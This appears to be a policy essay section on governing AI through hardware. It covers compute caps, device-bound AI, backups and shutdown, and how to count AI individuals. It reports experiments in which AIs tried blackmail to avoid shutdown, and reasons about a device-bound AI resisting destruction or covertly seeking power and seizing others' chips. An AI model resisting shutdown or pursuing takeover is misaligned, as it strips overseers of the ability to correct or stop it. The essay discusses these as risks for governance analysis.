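If 10 million of a chip's billion weights change in an hour, the ratio of changed weights to total weights is 1%. A sudden rise could mean that the AI was learning something new or that someone had tampered with it. The owner could publish the ratio without revealing any weights. This may be useful, but there has been little work on governing such hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to build controls into chips, doesn't systematically cover neuromorphic, quantum or optical computing.

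If an AI were bound to its device, a government could register each machine, as it does aircraft, without worrying that someone might send a copy of the AI abroad. But inspecting one machine would reveal less about the others, because each would have learned separately. A very efficient machine that ran on 20 watts might also be much harder to find than a data centre that uses as much power as a town, so officials would have to keep track of it from the factory onwards.

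### How low would a hardware limit have to be?

Some people want governments to ban powerful computers. According to *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, MIRI suggests restricting chips made with 28-nanometre or finer processes, or hardware that can do at least 15,840 trillion operations a second. Sixteen H100s can do about that many at 16-bit precision. Byrnes's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second for a human-level AI is less than a hundredth of this speed limit, so the speed limit would not stop the AI he expects.

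*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* looks for a safer level of computing power. It considers a Commodore 64, a home computer with 64 kibibytes of memory, almost certainly safe because a human vocabulary of 20,000 words would not fit without compression. It considers a Cray-1, a 1975 supercomputer with 8 mebibytes, probably safe because programmers have had that much power for decades without creating a general AI. One of the ten largest supercomputers, which does more than two trillion times as many operations a second as the Commodore, could almost certainly run a dangerous general AI.

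The safe limit is somewhere in this enormous range, and it would have to be well below the danger level because people can connect many small computers to make a large one. The post suggests a safety factor of at least a thousand. It puts the probable danger level at 80 trillion operations a second, so each computer could do at most 80 billion, far fewer than a modern phone. Governments would have to stop production of powerful chips and remove existing ones. According to the post, this might create a black market.

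*The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* raises a different problem. Let H₁ be the least hardware that can run any general AI, and H₂ the least that can run an ethical one. H₂ can't be below H₁, and the post argues that it is probably higher, because considering other beings takes extra computation. If a government sets its limit L so that

H₁ < L < H₂

then only an unethical general AI can exist. One commenter replied that an ethical AI would be so unlikely to arise by chance that this hardly matters. Another thought that H₂ might fall as researchers learn how to make AI ethical.

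The gap is possible, but nobody knows H₁ to within a factor of a thousand, and H₂ is even less certain. A stricter limit would also probably reduce the chance that anyone creates a general AI at all, as the post accepts.

If general AI needed a special chip, governments could restrict that chip and leave phones and laptops alone. This would be far cheaper than a general ban and much easier to defend to the public. The restriction would work only until someone found a way to run the AI on ordinary chips.

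### Backups and shutdown

If an AI is an ordinary file, destroying one data centre doesn't end it, because its owner can restore a backup elsewhere. Getting rid of a dangerous AI for good means finding every copy. But backups also mean that an owner who stops an AI as a precaution loses only some time if the alarm proves false, because they can start the same AI again.

If an AI could run only on one type of chip, switching off every chip of that type would stop it, even if a thousand people had the file. It could run again as soon as someone made more of those chips, so a lasting shutdown would also require control of the factories.

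Destroying a device-bound AI's machine would end it permanently, unless someone had already trained a student model to replace it. Switching off the power might not end it, because some analog memory keeps its settings without power, although they may drift. A government could end such an AI by destroying one building, but it couldn't reverse the decision if it was a mistake. An owner who had spent a year and hundreds of millions of dollars on training might hesitate too long before destroying the machine.

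A device-bound AI that needed to keep running to achieve its goals would have more reason to resist destruction than one with a backup. But a backup doesn't guarantee cooperation. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites experiments in which current AIs tried blackmail to avoid being shut down, although copying their weights would have been easy.

### One individual or many?

If someone starts a backup while the original is still running, it is unclear whether there is one AI or two. Arbel and colleagues use an imaginary example to explain why this matters to the law. A Claude agent makes 17 copies of itself to improve a home's internet connection, and the copies consult AIs from other companies. Three months later, the FBI reports that one or more AIs have been using a defence contractor's network. Nobody can say which AI did it, or even how many there were. That is a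 problem because a penalty can deter an AI only if it falls on that AI or on something it cares about.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, owned by people but run by AIs, that could own property and be sued. AIs need money and computing power to achieve their goals, so the AIs in charge would have a strong reason to share control only with AIs that shared their goals. The law could then deal with the company instead of counting copies. Scarce chips would strengthen the incentive to be selective, since losing them would hurt the company more.

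Philosophers face a similar problem when they ask which part of an AI system, if any, has a mind. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses several candidates, including the model, the hardware that runs it, and the "virtual instance", which is the model as it takes part in one conversation. The hardware is a poor candidate today because one conversation can move from a server in New York to others in Texas and California, and each server handles many conversations at once.

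They find the virtual instance more plausible, but they also take seriously two views based on the characters, or personas, that models adopt. One reason they favor the virtual instance is that a conversation has rich internal connections as well as a transcript. By the 101st token, Llama 3 70B has 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. These links depend on the KV cache, which engineers can move to another machine.

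None of this changes much if the AI is type-bound, since conversations could still move between chips of the same type. If the AI is device-bound, what it has learned stays in one machine, so the hardware is a much better candidate, and counting machines might be a reasonable way to count AIs. That wouldn't settle every case, because one piece of hardware can run separate models, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes, and a device-bound machine might also hold many conversations at once.

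It is also unclear whether a student trained to replace a failing machine would be the same individual. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) observes that people feel able to recognise Claude by its behaviour without deciding whether it survives a move to new hardware. Judged by behaviour, a good student might pass as the original, even if it had lost some rare skills.

### How much could a single machine do?

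An AI that can't make many copies of itself may still have enormous influence. One commenter on Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argued that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory, using GPUs or neuromorphic chips, and easily outcompete humanity. Another recalled the comparison that birds may use less energy per mile than jet planes, but jets are faster and carry passengers. Cannell's claims about efficiency therefore don't limit how capable a large machine could be.

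Even a machine of ordinary size could do a great deal. If it held 50 conversations at once, day and night, it would do 8,400 hours of work a week, as much as 210 people working 40 hours each. Its influence would be greater still if it also thought faster or better than people. Over a network, it could write software, advise governments, run companies and direct thousands of ordinary AI programs, which could be easy to copy even if the machine itself was not.

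The owner of a device-bound AI, or a government, would know where it was and could cut its connections or its power. But they would have to recognise the danger in time, and people who had come to depend on the machine might not want to switch it off. Cannell expects a power-seeking AI to work slowly and covertly, and thinks it could be patient because it need not die. But a device-bound AI would have to achieve its aims, or find a successor, before its hardware wore out.

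Scarce hardware also affects who has power. When an AI runs on common accelerators, competitors can rent the same chips and eventually develop something similar. If one company owns the only machines that can run a general AI, it can decide who uses them and at what price. A government that controlled the chips could deny them to criminals, but also to foreign rivals or domestic opponents. Sastry and colleagues list this concentration of power among the risks of governing AI through chips, and recommend that governments limit controls to industrial-scale computing and review them regularly.

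Common hardware might not prevent such concentration either. Byrnes thinks the first superintelligence could overpower all its competitors wherever it appeared, partly by taking over chips that others had failed to protect. If the hardware were scarce, its owner would start with a lead that lasted until someone else could make the chip. If that took two years, the owner could extend the lead by buying up the factory's future output in the meantime.
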